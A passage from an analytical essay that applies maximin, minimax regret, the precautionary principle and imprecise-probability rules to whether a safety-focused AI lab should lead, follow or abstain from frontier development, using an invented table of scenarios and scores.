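The lab's decision more or less meets the condition about probabilities. Stefánsson goes further in *Catastrophic Risk*, saying we arguably cannot even tell whether human extinction caused by AI is more or less likely than other events. He suggests maximin as one possible response, along with waiting for more information or choosing an option that keeps later choices open.

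The condition about small gains fails. Abstain guarantees only a 10 in 100 chance of avoiding catastrophe, and nobody would be indifferent to raising that to 70. The build-to-steer strategy is meant to make survival more likely, and in Effort building does so. Critics of the labs might reply that the real gains from building are profits and faster products, which humanity could do without, but that would be a good objection only to a company that built just for money.

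Hubin thinks Rawls's argument works only if the cautious option is at least about as good as the others in every world and vastly better in at least one. Abstain meets this condition except in Effort, where it is 25 points behind Lead. It is only 3 points behind in Easy, and it is 5 ahead in Hard and 30 ahead in Time. Someone who ruled out Effort could therefore make a strong case for precaution. Someone who ruled out Time could make a similar case for Lead, which would then risk 5 points in Hard for a possible gain of 25 in Effort. Hubin adds that the worlds where the cautious option is better must have more than a negligible probability, so even this argument requires a rough idea of the odds.

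Abstain, like Lead and Follow, has outcomes that nobody could accept. In Hard, the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent even if the lab stays out. As Hubin points out, Rawls has to assume that at least one option is satisfactory whatever happens, and a rule for choosing cannot provide one if none exists.

The remaining condition is that threats must be realistic. The experiments and incidents so far are enough to treat loss of control as a realistic threat. But maximin's result depends on Hard, so the lab would also have to decide whether Hard is realistic. If it isn't, the worst scores are 30 for Lead and 45 for the other two, and Rawls's tie-breaking rule picks Follow. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that nobody can set such a threshold sensibly without numbers. For example, we might tolerate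 a 0.01 per cent risk of a nuclear accident but not a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Once we have the numbers, he says, we might as well use them to compare costs and benefits.

### Precaution in AI policy

The best-known legal arguments for precaution about AI concern what governments should do. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. He argues that policymakers can reasonably follow maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure, and that AI is a prime example of such a technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that international law could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI because the science on its threat to humanity is unsettled.

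Tokson says in support of his case that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. The overall median in the AI Impacts survey was only 5 per cent, but his argument doesn't depend on the higher figure, because a 5 per cent chance is not trivial.

The argument is harder to apply to a single lab, because a lab that abstains restrains only itself and a less careful rival could take its place. A government can prevent this domestically by restraining every developer in its territory. Someone could therefore accept everything Tokson says and conclude that the lab should keep building while it campaigns for regulation.

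Sunstein is sympathetic to maximin but worries that a society that spent whatever it took to remove each uncertain danger of catastrophe might have nothing left for very bad dangers that are 90 per cent likely. He therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and how much people lose by avoiding it. In the invented table, choosing Abstain over Lead gains 5 points in Hard and may lose 25 in Effort. With the Hard scores swapped, choosing Lead over Abstain gains 5 points and may lose 30 in Time. On Sunstein's test, maximin is a poor guide in both cases because it risks a large loss to avoid a small one.

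He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting would be unwise. If that leads to too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". A regulator can accept unnecessary safety tests on these grounds, but a lab can't justify abstaining this way if its absence might itself lead to a catastrophe.

Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle altogether. He imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Maximin requires the regulator to refuse the drug, which he thinks cannot be right. He wants agencies to start with numerical estimates of costs and benefits, and to add a qualitative argument whenever the result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. This is sensible advice for the drug, because the trials provide evidence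 for the numbers, but applying it to the lab again requires asking how likely Effort is.

People who accept precaution may still disagree about how much to count as one decision. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points out that one slightly more advanced model may add too little risk to trigger the precautionary principle, although a long series of them would. Suppose, with invented figures, that precaution starts at a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and that each new model carries a 0.5 per cent risk. A lab could approve 30 models one at a time without any of them reaching the threshold, but their combined risk would be about 14 per cent.

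The principle leaves open whether the lab should judge each model separately or the whole series together. Judging the series seems better here, because a lab that decides to compete at the frontier commits to building many models. But supporters of building can apply the same reasoning to staying out, since each additional year may look harmless even if ten years without a careful lab at the frontier would be dangerous.

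### Catastrophe on both sides

All of this assumes that one option is the cautious one, which supporters of the build-to-steer strategy deny. If a careful lab withdraws, a careless developer may build the system that causes a catastrophe, or an authoritarian government may use AI to take permanent control. Phillips-Robins lists "technologically enabled authoritarianism" as a separate catastrophic risk. The lab cannot rule out these outcomes, so the strong precautionary principle forbids Abstain. It also forbids Lead and Follow, because the lab cannot rule out a catastrophe caused by its own models or by the race they encourage. The lab has to choose one of the three, so the principle can't guide its choice.

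Many technologies raise the same difficulty. Phillips-Robins mentions research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or might start it. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, thinks a workable idea of precaution has to consider every option, including leaving things as they are, and has to count what is given up for each precaution, which he calls the "price of precaution". This is usually money or convenience. In Effort, choosing Abstain over Lead lowers humanity's chance of survival by 25 percentage points.

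Caring more about disaster doesn't help the lab choose. Buchak proposes a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones. In her climate example, the rule supports limits on emissions, because a society that greatly fears disaster will give up some industry to make it less likely. But if survival is all that matters, the lab's decision has only two final outcomes, so giving catastrophe extra weight makes every option look worse without changing their order. If the four worlds are equally likely, Follow has the best chance of avoiding catastrophe, so someone who dreads extinction and someone fairly relaxed about it should both choose it.

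One could argue that precaution still favors one option because the dangers differ in kind. Extinction is final, whereas even a very stable dictatorship might fall, so perhaps the lab should accept some risk of tyranny to reduce the risk of extinction. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of authoritarian control, but not to the fear of careless builders, whose AI could cause extinction just as easily as the lab's own. The table already leaves out any dictatorship that might end, and in Effort, Abstain still does much worse than Lead.

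Drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Vredenburgh also distinguishes sudden catastrophes from gradual ones. A sudden catastrophe would come from whoever controlled the means to cause it, as in a nuclear war. A gradual one would build up as many institutions came to depend on AI, until a shock brought them down together, much as a financial crisis spreads through banks that have all grown fragile. Both kinds could happen whether or not a particular lab builds. The lab can at least try to stop its own model from causing a sudden disaster. It can do much less about the gradual kind, because other companies' products would make society dependent on AI even if the lab abstained.

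The other way is to argue that one danger has better evidence. Critics of the strategy might say that a lab's models are real, while the harm from its absence is a guess about what rivals would do. But the claim that building models does harm by speeding up the race also depends on a guess about what rivals would do. Both arguments also assume that advanced AI can cause a catastrophe, so evidence for that supports them equally.

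Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that very high standards of proof can make governments systematically neglect some risks, and that in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, calls for better evidence were a way of playing down the harm. A lab that ignored the danger of acceleration until someone proved it would be excusing itself for lack of evidence that only its competitors hold. The danger of abstaining should not be dismissed for lack of proof either, since nobody can observe the disasters that a missing lab would have prevented.

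Evidence can still show that one danger is more likely than the other. A critic could reasonably say that if Anthropic withdrew, most of its customers would go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose safety grades are only slightly lower, and not to the developers with the worst grades. That would lower the estimated probability of harm from careless developers, but a lab that weighs probabilities is no longer choosing by the worst case.

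### Causing a disaster or failing to prevent one

The remaining reply is that causing a disaster is morally worse than failing to prevent one. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. Similarly, a lab whose own AI destroys humanity has caused the disaster, while a lab that abstains has only failed to prevent a disaster caused by a rival's AI. Precaution would then forbid Lead and Follow and permit Abstain, even if the lab had no idea of the odds.

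Munthe similarly distinguishes threats that exist whatever the decision maker does, such as a meteorite, from threats that come from otherwise valuable human projects. People have to decide how much effort to devote to the first kind and whether to accept the second kind at all. To a lab that might abstain, a rival's AI looks like the first kind of threat and the lab's own AI looks like the second.

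The line is less clear when a lab harms people through its rivals. Suppose it releases a strong model, a competitor skips some safety tests to catch up, and the competitor's system causes the catastrophe. The lab did more than stand by, but the competitor itself chose to skip the tests. Most of the damage that Lead does in Time happens this way.

Some philosophers also use the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. Vredenburgh uses it to criticise a regulator who deliberately allows weak safety rules in the hope that an accident will lead to a ban on dangerous AI. The regulator would be using the victims as a means to an end. A safety-focused lab differs because it doesn't want the race to speed up and gains nothing for safety if it does. But the doctrine usually allows foreseen harm only when the good is large enough to justify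 it, so the lab still has to compare the harm with the good.

The lab's case also differs from the river case because someone who pushes one person in to save five others harms a person who gains nothing. Everyone whom the lab's AI endangers is also in danger from its rivals' AI. If building lowered the total risk, it would lower the risk for each of them, and each would have a reason to want the lab to build. They would have a strong complaint if the lab built without good grounds for thinking that it lowered the risk, especially since the lab never asked them.

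The distinction therefore seems to be a better reason to demand stronger evidence before building than to forbid building. Suppose the lab takes an invented 5 points off Lead's expected value because Lead might cause a catastrophe, and an invented 2.5 points off Follow's because it does half as much damage to the timetable. With the earlier probabilities for Easy and Hard, Abstain is now best when the probability of Effort is below 0.40, instead of about 0.32, and Lead is best only when it is above about 0.57, instead of about 0.46. A lab that thinks causing a disaster is worse than allowing one still needs evidence that its rivals will copy its methods, and needs more of it than a lab that sees no difference.

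## Choosing by the largest regret

Under maximin, the lab's choice depends entirely on Hard, where all three options do badly and differ by only a few points. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this pessimism in his 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. As Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. His alternative was minimax regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best one available in a given scenario, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, also credit the economist Jürg Niehans with the rule.

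### The regret table

An option's regret in a world is the highest score any available option gets there, minus the option's own score. In the invented table, Lead scores highest in Easy (98) and Effort (70), and Abstain scores highest in Time (60) and Hard (10).

| Option | Easy | Effort | Time | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Follow | 1 | 8 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
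| Abstain | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Minimax regret therefore selects Follow. A lab that follows gives up at most 15 percentage points of humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe, whichever world is real.

Three reasonable views of Hard led to three different choices under maximin. Under minimax regret they all lead to Follow, because no regret in Hard exceeds 5 points whether Abstain scores highest, Lead scores highest, or all the options tie. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as an advantage. Like Sunstein, they object to risking a large loss to avoid a small one. They also compared the two rules on random tables of costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. The difference is small, and a decision about AI may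 not resemble a random table.

The lab could give more weight to small differences between low scores by dividing each option's chance by the best available chance, instead of subtracting. The lowest shares are then 50 per cent for Lead, 64 per cent for Abstain and 75 per cent for Follow, so Follow still wins.

Like maximin, the rule gives Lead the same rank as leading while keeping safety methods secret, because both have a largest regret of 30 points in Time. The lab should therefore still discard dominated options first.

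### Why the middle option wins

Deleting Easy and Hard from the table would not change any option's largest regret, so the result depends on Effort and Time, the two worlds that Hurwicz's rule leaves out. But the regret rule ignores how likely those worlds are. Someone who thinks Time has one chance in a thousand must still count Lead's 30 points in full, as long as Time is on the list. Without Time, the largest regrets would be 5 for Lead, 8 for Follow and 25 for Abstain, and the rule would choose Lead. A lab that can defend a range of probabilities can reduce this problem by applying the rule to average regrets, weighted by those probabilities.

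British electricity planners have run into the same difficulty. In 2015 National Grid used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. It considered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme ones determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would not have changed the result unless one of them became more extreme than those two. The planners therefore had to argue about which extreme scenarios to include, even though they had avoided arguing about probabilities.

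Minimax regret also tends to favour compromises. If Follow scored 57.5 in Effort, halfway between the other two, it would hardly ever have the highest expected value, but its largest regret would still be 15.

The rule can even select a bad compromise. Suppose that following did most of the harm of leading and had little of the influence, so that Follow scored 96, 46, 36 and 7. Its largest regret would be 24, still below Abstain's 25, so the rule would choose it. But tossing a coin between Lead and Abstain would give a better average score in every world. The original Follow doesn't have this fault, since it has the highest expected value for some probabilities of Effort. But the fact that minimax regret selects it is only weak support for staying close to the frontier, because the rule would also have selected many worse versions of Follow.

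Regret can also favour the option that people know least about. Manski gives an example from research on young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11 per cent of them, and 23 per cent of that group committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89 per cent, 41 per cent committed none. Nobody knows how either group would have behaved under the other sentence. If we allow every possibility, confining everyone might do up to 45 percentage points worse than confining nobody, and confining nobody might do up to 55 points worse than confining everyone. Minimax regret therefore selects confinement despite its worse record, because confinement might have worked very well on the many offenders who never received it.

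Someone who allowed for every imaginable effect of a careful lab's absence could end up favouring Abstain for a similar reason. Evidence of how rivals have behaved is therefore useful even without probabilities, because it limits the scores a judge can reasonably put in the table.

### An unchosen option that changes the result

Suppose the lab considers only Lead and Abstain. Their largest regrets are still 30 and 25, so minimax regret selects Abstain. Someone then proposes Sprint, an all-out push for a decisive lead, with invented scores of 99 in Easy, 80 in Effort, 20 in Time and 3 in Hard. Sprint raises the best scores in Easy and Effort, which increases the regrets of Lead and Abstain there.

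| Option | Easy | Effort | Time | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Abstain | 4 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Sprint | 0 | 0 | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Adding Sprint to the list has changed the choice from Abstain to Lead, even though the lab has rejected Sprint. If Follow is also on the list, Follow wins with a largest regret of 18.

Halpern and Leung show the same effect with a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with a load of cupcakes. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and count the broken cupcakes, and minimax regret selects counting. If the robot gets another option with twice the possible gains and losses of carrying on, the rule selects carrying on instead.

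The statistician Herman Chernoff called this a very serious objection in 1954. He felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a condition decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example supports him, because Lead is 25 points better than Abstain in Effort and 30 points worse in Time whether or not Sprint is an option.

Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must meet the condition. For Manski, regret measures how far a decision falls short of the best that the decision maker could have done. On that view Sprint is relevant, because if it would score 80 in Effort, a lab that abstained would fall 35 points short of the best option there instead of 25. Manski adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*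 (2011) treats violations of Chernoff's condition as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the person has no settled probabilities. If so, a lab in this position may well violate it.

Manski's point about dominated options doesn't help the lab much in choosing between Lead and Abstain, because neither is dominated. His argument about falling short is stronger, but it works only if the lab could actually choose Sprint.

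Minimax regret also gives no fixed ranking of options, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, and comparing options in pairs can even lead in a circle. Suppose option X scores 30, 20 and 10 in three possible worlds, option Y scores 10, 30 and 20, and option Z scores 20, 10 and 30. When X is compared with Y, X wins because its largest regret is 10 and Y's is 20. By the same calculation, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If a company's board compared two of the options and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order would control the result.

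### What each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules like these through axioms, simple conditions that a good rule might satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, extend that work. In their version, maximin and minimax regret share several axioms, such as preferring an option that does better in every world. Maximin also satisfies Chernoff's condition, while minimax regret instead satisfies the condition that a risk common to every option should not affect the choice.

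Maximin breaks that condition. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a government takes over every lab before this lab's choice matters. Suppose also that the chance of survival after a takeover is 95 per cent in Easy, 60 per cent in Time and Hard, and 20 per cent in Effort, where official secrecy stops safety methods from spreading. Averaging these invented figures with the original scores gives a lowest score of 34 for Follow and 32.5 for both Lead and Abstain. Maximin now selects Follow instead of Abstain because of an event that the lab cannot influence. Minimax regret still selects Follow, because every regret halves.

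Giving every world the same probability satisfies both of these conditions but fails a third.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change the order of the others | Yes | No | Yes |
| A risk that is the same for every option does not change the order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a world in two does not change the order | Yes | Yes | No |

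Minimax regret still satisfies a weaker form of Chernoff's condition. A new option can change the order of the others only if it beats all of them in at least one world. Adding Follow to a list of Lead and Abstain doesn't change their regrets, because Follow isn't the best option in any world. Adding Sprint does change them, because it is the best in both Easy and Effort.

Anderson and Zachary prove that a rule based on regrets can fully satisfy Chernoff's condition only if it ranks the options by expected value for some set of probabilities. Their proof covers choices among at least three options and any continuous rule under which more regret never makes an option look better. A lab that turned to regret because it could not defend a probability, and used a rule that meets the condition, would therefore still be relying on probabilities it had not chosen.

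Savage himself came to prefer probabilities. In a 1971 preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of the statisticians he disagreed with.

### Defending the list of options

Menu dependence is a practical danger because whoever lists the options can influence the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option that is extremely good in that scenario and bad in the others. They warn that this leaves decisions open to gaming when firms propose the projects that a public planner chooses between.

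Both sides of the argument about AI could do this. A critic of the labs might add Obstruct, in which the lab closes and spends its money on advanced chips that it leaves unused, to slow everyone else down. If Obstruct has invented scores of 94, 20, 75 and 10, the largest regrets are 45 for Lead, 30 for Follow, 25 for Abstain and 50 for Obstruct, so Abstain beats Follow. A supporter of building could instead propose a more optimistic version of Sprint that scores 93 in Effort rather than 80. Follow's largest regret would then be 31 and Lead's would still be 30, so Lead would win.

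As one remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median option in each world, because one extreme proposal has little effect on a median. In the original table, however, Follow is the median in every world, so this version favours the middle option even more.

A judge should therefore justify the list of options before calculating any regrets. The options that score best in some world need the most careful checking, because the regret of every other option in that world is measured against them. The lab must be able to carry them out, and their scores need as much evidence as the winning option's score. The judge should also look for missing options that would do much better in some world, because leaving out a good option can change the result as easily as adding a bad one.

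### Whose regret counts

The list of options also depends on who is choosing. A government might be able to order a general halt, with invented scores of 94, 75, 80 and 60. Its largest regret from a halt would be only 4 points, compared with 55 for Lead, 52 for Follow and 50 for Abstain. Those three regrets all occur in Hard, where a halt would score much better. A lab cannot order a halt, so its own list should leave that option out. Including it would change which of the lab's three real options has the smallest largest regret, from Follow to Abstain.

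The scores depend on whose interests they measure. Suppose the lab's owners value being first as much as 16 extra points of survival, and being close behind as much as 8. Lead's largest regret then falls to 14 and Follow's rises to 16, so the owners would choose Lead. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory takes a decision maker's preferences as given, so it cannot show that the owners are wrong to value the lab's position. But a lab that defends its strategy by its effect on humanity should use the public's scores, which include no bonus for the lab's success.

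Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. The need to justify decisions could be a poor guide for a lab, because the public would blame it for a disaster its own model caused but would probably never know about one its safety methods could have prevented. A chief executive who wanted to avoid blame would count the regrets of building and overlook those of abstaining.

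In minimax regret, regret is the difference between two scores, which the lab can calculate before anything happens. Manski calls "maximum regret" shorthand for the most by which a decision could fall short of the best one. Economists also study regret as a feeling, and some argue that people will accept a lower expected return to avoid it. Minimax regret doesn't depend on that feeling, so the rule still applies if extinction would leave nobody to have it. Lead's regret in Time is 30 points whether humanity dies out or survives by luck.

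### Plans that the lab later abandons

Labs make decisions in stages, and each decision can remove later options. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a student who uses minimax regret to plan the two days before an exam. She decides to play on the first day and study on the second. On the second day it is too late to study on both days, so she drops that option, recalculates her regrets and decides to play again.

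A lab that plans to build now and stop later can make the same mistake. For simplicity, we leave out Follow and assume that leading for a year and then stopping would score 55 in Effort and 44 in Time, with little difference in the other worlds. At the start, the plan's largest regret is 16 points, compared with 30 for leading throughout and 25 for abstaining, so the lab adopts it.

A year later, abstaining from the beginning is no longer an option for the lab. If it compares only the two options it has left, the best score in Time is 44 instead of 60. The largest regret is now 14 points for continuing and 15 for stopping, so the lab continues. It ends up leading throughout, which had the largest regret of the three options at the start, even though it has learned nothing new.

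The lab can avoid this by keeping Abstain in the comparison even though it can no longer choose it. Continuing then has a regret of 30 and stopping has a regret of 16, so the lab stops as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options in the comparison always prevents such reversals if the decision maker learns nothing new. Here it keeps the lab to a better plan, though some philosophers and economists think it irrational to care about options that are no longer available. The lab could also keep to the plan by fixing a stopping rule in advance.

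New evidence can still lead the lab to abandon its plan. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) give the example of a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs, then rejects a drug whose trial results meet every condition. They show that people who choose a plan by minimax regret may also want to drop it once the data arrive.

Lim and Park suggest a way to anticipate this. When they treat the decision as a game against nature and the game has an equilibrium, the minimax-regret plan also has the highest expected value for a particular set of probabilities. In the invented table, a lab that can choose by lottery minimises its largest regret, at 11.7 points, by following with a probability of 78 per cent and abstaining otherwise. The probabilities that match this plan are 47 per cent for Effort, 53 per cent for Time, and zero for Easy and Hard. If the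 lab would find it unreasonable to act on those probabilities, it may not keep to the plan when evidence about its rivals arrives.

Lim and Park also propose rules that avoid the problem. These rules require probabilities for what the evidence will show, but not for the possible worlds. A lab would have to estimate, for example, how likely its rivals are to adopt its next safety practice within a year. It could check that forecast after the year ended, which it cannot do with an estimate of whether Effort or Time is the true world.

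## Choosing with a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret don't use what the lab knows about how likely each world is. A lab that can defend a range for Effort, but no single figure, can use that range by working with a probability set, which contains every assignment of probabilities consistent with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs.

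Suppose the lab can defend only a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for *p*, the probability of Effort, and keeps the earlier figures of 0.2 for Easy and 0.1 for Hard. The remaining 0.7 − *p* again goes to Time. All these numbers are invented, like the scores in the table.

| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.2 | Expected value at *p* = 0.5 | Largest shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 49.1 | 61.1 | 9.9 |
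| Follow | 55.1 | 60.2 | 3.9 |
| Abstain | 59.0 | 54.5 | 6.6 |

Each expected value rises or falls steadily with *p*, so the highest and lowest figures are always at the ends of the range.

### Rules that pick one option

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler analysed a cautious rule in 1989. It chooses the option with the best guaranteed expected value, which is the lowest expected value the option has under any probability in the set. Follow has the highest guaranteed expected value, at 55.1, slightly ahead of Abstain at 54.5 and well ahead of Lead at 49.1.

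If the set contained every possible probability, this rule would be the same as maximin, because one committee member would be certain of Hard. If it contained only one, the rule would be the same as maximizing expected value. Here every member gives Hard a probability of 0.1, so the options' small differences in score in that world can't decide the result by themselves.

A lab can also judge each option by its regret, which is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option at the same *p*. Lead's regret is highest at *p* = 0.2, where it is 9.9 points behind Abstain. Follow is never more than 3.9 points behind the best option, so it again does best.

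Halpern and Leung define expected regret slightly differently. They average the regrets from each world, which amounts to comparing the lab with someone who knew which world was true. The largest averages are 15.5 for Lead, 9.5 for Follow and 13.1 for Abstain. Both measures favour Follow here, but if the range were 0.2 to 0.4, the first would favour Abstain, whose largest shortfall would be 2.5, while Halpern and Leung's would still favour Follow.

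### Rules that may leave several options

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that someone with a range of probabilities often has more than one acceptable choice. His test, E-admissibility, keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. A more permissive test, maximality, drops an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

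The two tests can give different results for a compromise. Suppose rivals took less notice of a lab in second place, so that Follow scored 55 in Effort instead of 62. Follow would then beat Lead when *p* was below about 0.35 and beat Abstain when *p* was above about 0.41. Maximality would keep Follow because neither alternative is better throughout the range, but E-admissibility would reject it because it never beats both at the same *p*. Rejecting it seems right, because tossing a coin between Lead and Abstain would have a higher expected value at every *p* from 0.2 to 0.5.

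With the original scores, all three options pass both tests. Abstain is best at the bottom of the range, Follow in the middle and Lead at the top. The tests therefore neither require nor rule out the build-to-steer strategy. A narrower range can partly or fully settle the question.

| Range for *p* | Options that pass both tests |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Abstain |
| 0.2 to 0.45 | Follow, Abstain |
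| 0.2 to 0.5 | Lead, Follow, Abstain |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | Lead, Follow |
| 0.47 to 0.6 | Lead |

Critics who want a lab to stop competing for first place only have to show that the probability of Effort is below about 0.46, not that Effort is unlikely, because Follow beats Lead at any probability below that threshold. Supporters can make the case for building in some form, without saying how close to the front the lab should be, by showing that the probability is above about 0.32.

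### Whether "undecided" is an answer

A rule that permits every option gives the lab no advice. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that representing beliefs as ranges of probabilities leads to this kind of paralysis, which he sees as a flaw in the beliefs themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason for using ranges is to represent options that a person can't compare.

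It also quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent has judged two options equally good, so a small improvement to either settles the choice, while someone who is undecided has made no such judgement. If a donation made Abstain one point better in every world, Abstain would have the highest expected value up to a *p* of about 0.35 instead of 0.32. Follow and Lead would still be best at higher values in the range, so the lab would still be undecided.

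This verdict is reasonable as a description of the evidence. One well-informed person might put *p* at 0.25 and another at 0.5, and neither could show the other was wrong. But the lab has to choose one option, so it needs a further reason. Levi's theory allows additional tests that reflect the decision maker's values. A lab that cared about guarantees could apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to the remaining options and choose Follow. Without a further reason, a lab that defends building as "permissible" has to accept that closing down would be permissible too.

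### A series of permissible mistakes

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people never have ranges of probabilities, because no rule for acting on them is acceptable. Imagine someone whose probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 per cent. They know they are about to be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

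Anyone who takes both bets is sure to gain 5 dollars. But the expected value of Bet A alone ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars, and that of Bet B alone ranges from −7.50 to 10 dollars. A permissive rule such as Levi's therefore allows the person to refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B. The person loses no money by refusing both, but passes up a certain 5 dollars. Elga considers this irrational whatever the person thinks about the weather.

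A lab could make the same kind of mistake over a longer period. It might lead for a year, which Levi's test permits because *p* could be 0.5, and then stop, which the test permits because *p* could be 0.2. On the earlier scores, leading and then stopping gets 55 in Effort and 44 in Time, while Follow gets 62 and 45. Each decision passes the test, but together they do worse than Follow in both of the worlds that matter most.

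Elga considers several ways to avoid the problem. The person could use the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent, and would then never refuse both bets. But Elga thinks it would be very strange if evidence too vague to fix a probability still fixed the value of a 100-dollar ticket at exactly 45 dollars. The person could instead plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replies that if the person cares only about money, they gain or lose the same from Bet B whether or not they refused Bet A, so the earlier refusal can't change what it is rational to do.

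Critics found a gap in this argument. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) accepts that the argument doesn't work against the rule of best guaranteed expected value. A person who follows that rule and looks ahead can see that if they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B and be certain to gain 5 dollars. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing, so they accept both. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends ranges more broadly and argues that people who have them can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

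The planning reply also works better for a lab than for Elga's gambler, who by assumption gets nothing from keeping to a plan. A lab's employees, rivals and regulators all respond to whether it does what it said it would. Its board can also compare whole courses of action in advance and reject any that does worse than Follow in both Effort and Time. Elga's argument gives a lab a good reason not to judge each year's decision separately, but only a weak reason to invent a precise probability.

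### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something relevant usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen it, which philosophers call dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a statement you know nothing about and its denial, and writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. Paint hides which side is which. Before the toss, your probability of heads is one half. The coin then lands with the statement showing, so it has landed heads if the statement is true. Since you have no idea whether it is, your probability of heads now runs from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had been showing.

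A lab could face a similar problem when it watches its rivals. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of exactly 0.35 to each of Effort and Time, then waits to see whether a rival publishes a safety framework. The rival might publish because it is copying the lab, or to hide a rush to release new models. Let the chance of publication be *q* in Effort, 1 − *q* in Time, and one half in Easy and Hard. The lab knows only that *q* is between 0.2 and 0.7.

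If the rival publishes, the probability of Effort becomes 0.7*q*, which runs from 0.14 to 0.49. If it doesn't, the probability becomes 0.7(1 − *q*), which runs from 0.21 to 0.56. Follow had the highest expected value before the news, but afterwards all three options pass Levi's test, whether or not the rival publishes.

This also shows a drawback of best guaranteed expected value, the rule that avoided the problem with the two bets. Elga notes that people who follow it will sometimes give something up to avoid relevant information, and the same happens here. Under this rule, the lab chooses Abstain if the rival publishes and Follow if it doesn't. If *q* is really 0.7, this gives an average expected value of about 55.0. A lab that never heard the news would choose Follow and have an expected value of 57.65. A lab that foresaw this would give up as much as 2.7 points of humanity's chance of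 survival to avoid learning what its rival did.

Defenders of ranges reply that the news only seems irrelevant. A committee member who thinks *q* is high should treat publication as evidence for Effort, and one who thinks it is low should treat it as evidence for Time. Both are reasoning correctly, and the range reflects their disagreement. Perhaps the starting figure of exactly 0.35 is the odd part, because it was less secure than it looked. This explains why the range widens, but it doesn't make it sensible to pay not to hear the news. The lab could avoid doing so by committing to Follow before the news arrives, or by first finding out whether companies that publish frameworks keep to them.

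Very wide ranges have the opposite problem, because evidence may not change them at all. Suppose the lab sees evidence that is three times as likely in Effort as in Time, and the probabilities of Easy and Hard stay the same. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 for the probability of Effort rises to 0.38 to 0.62, which eliminates Abstain. But a range of 0 to 0.7 would stay the same, because committee members who are certain that Effort is false, or that Time is false, stay certain.

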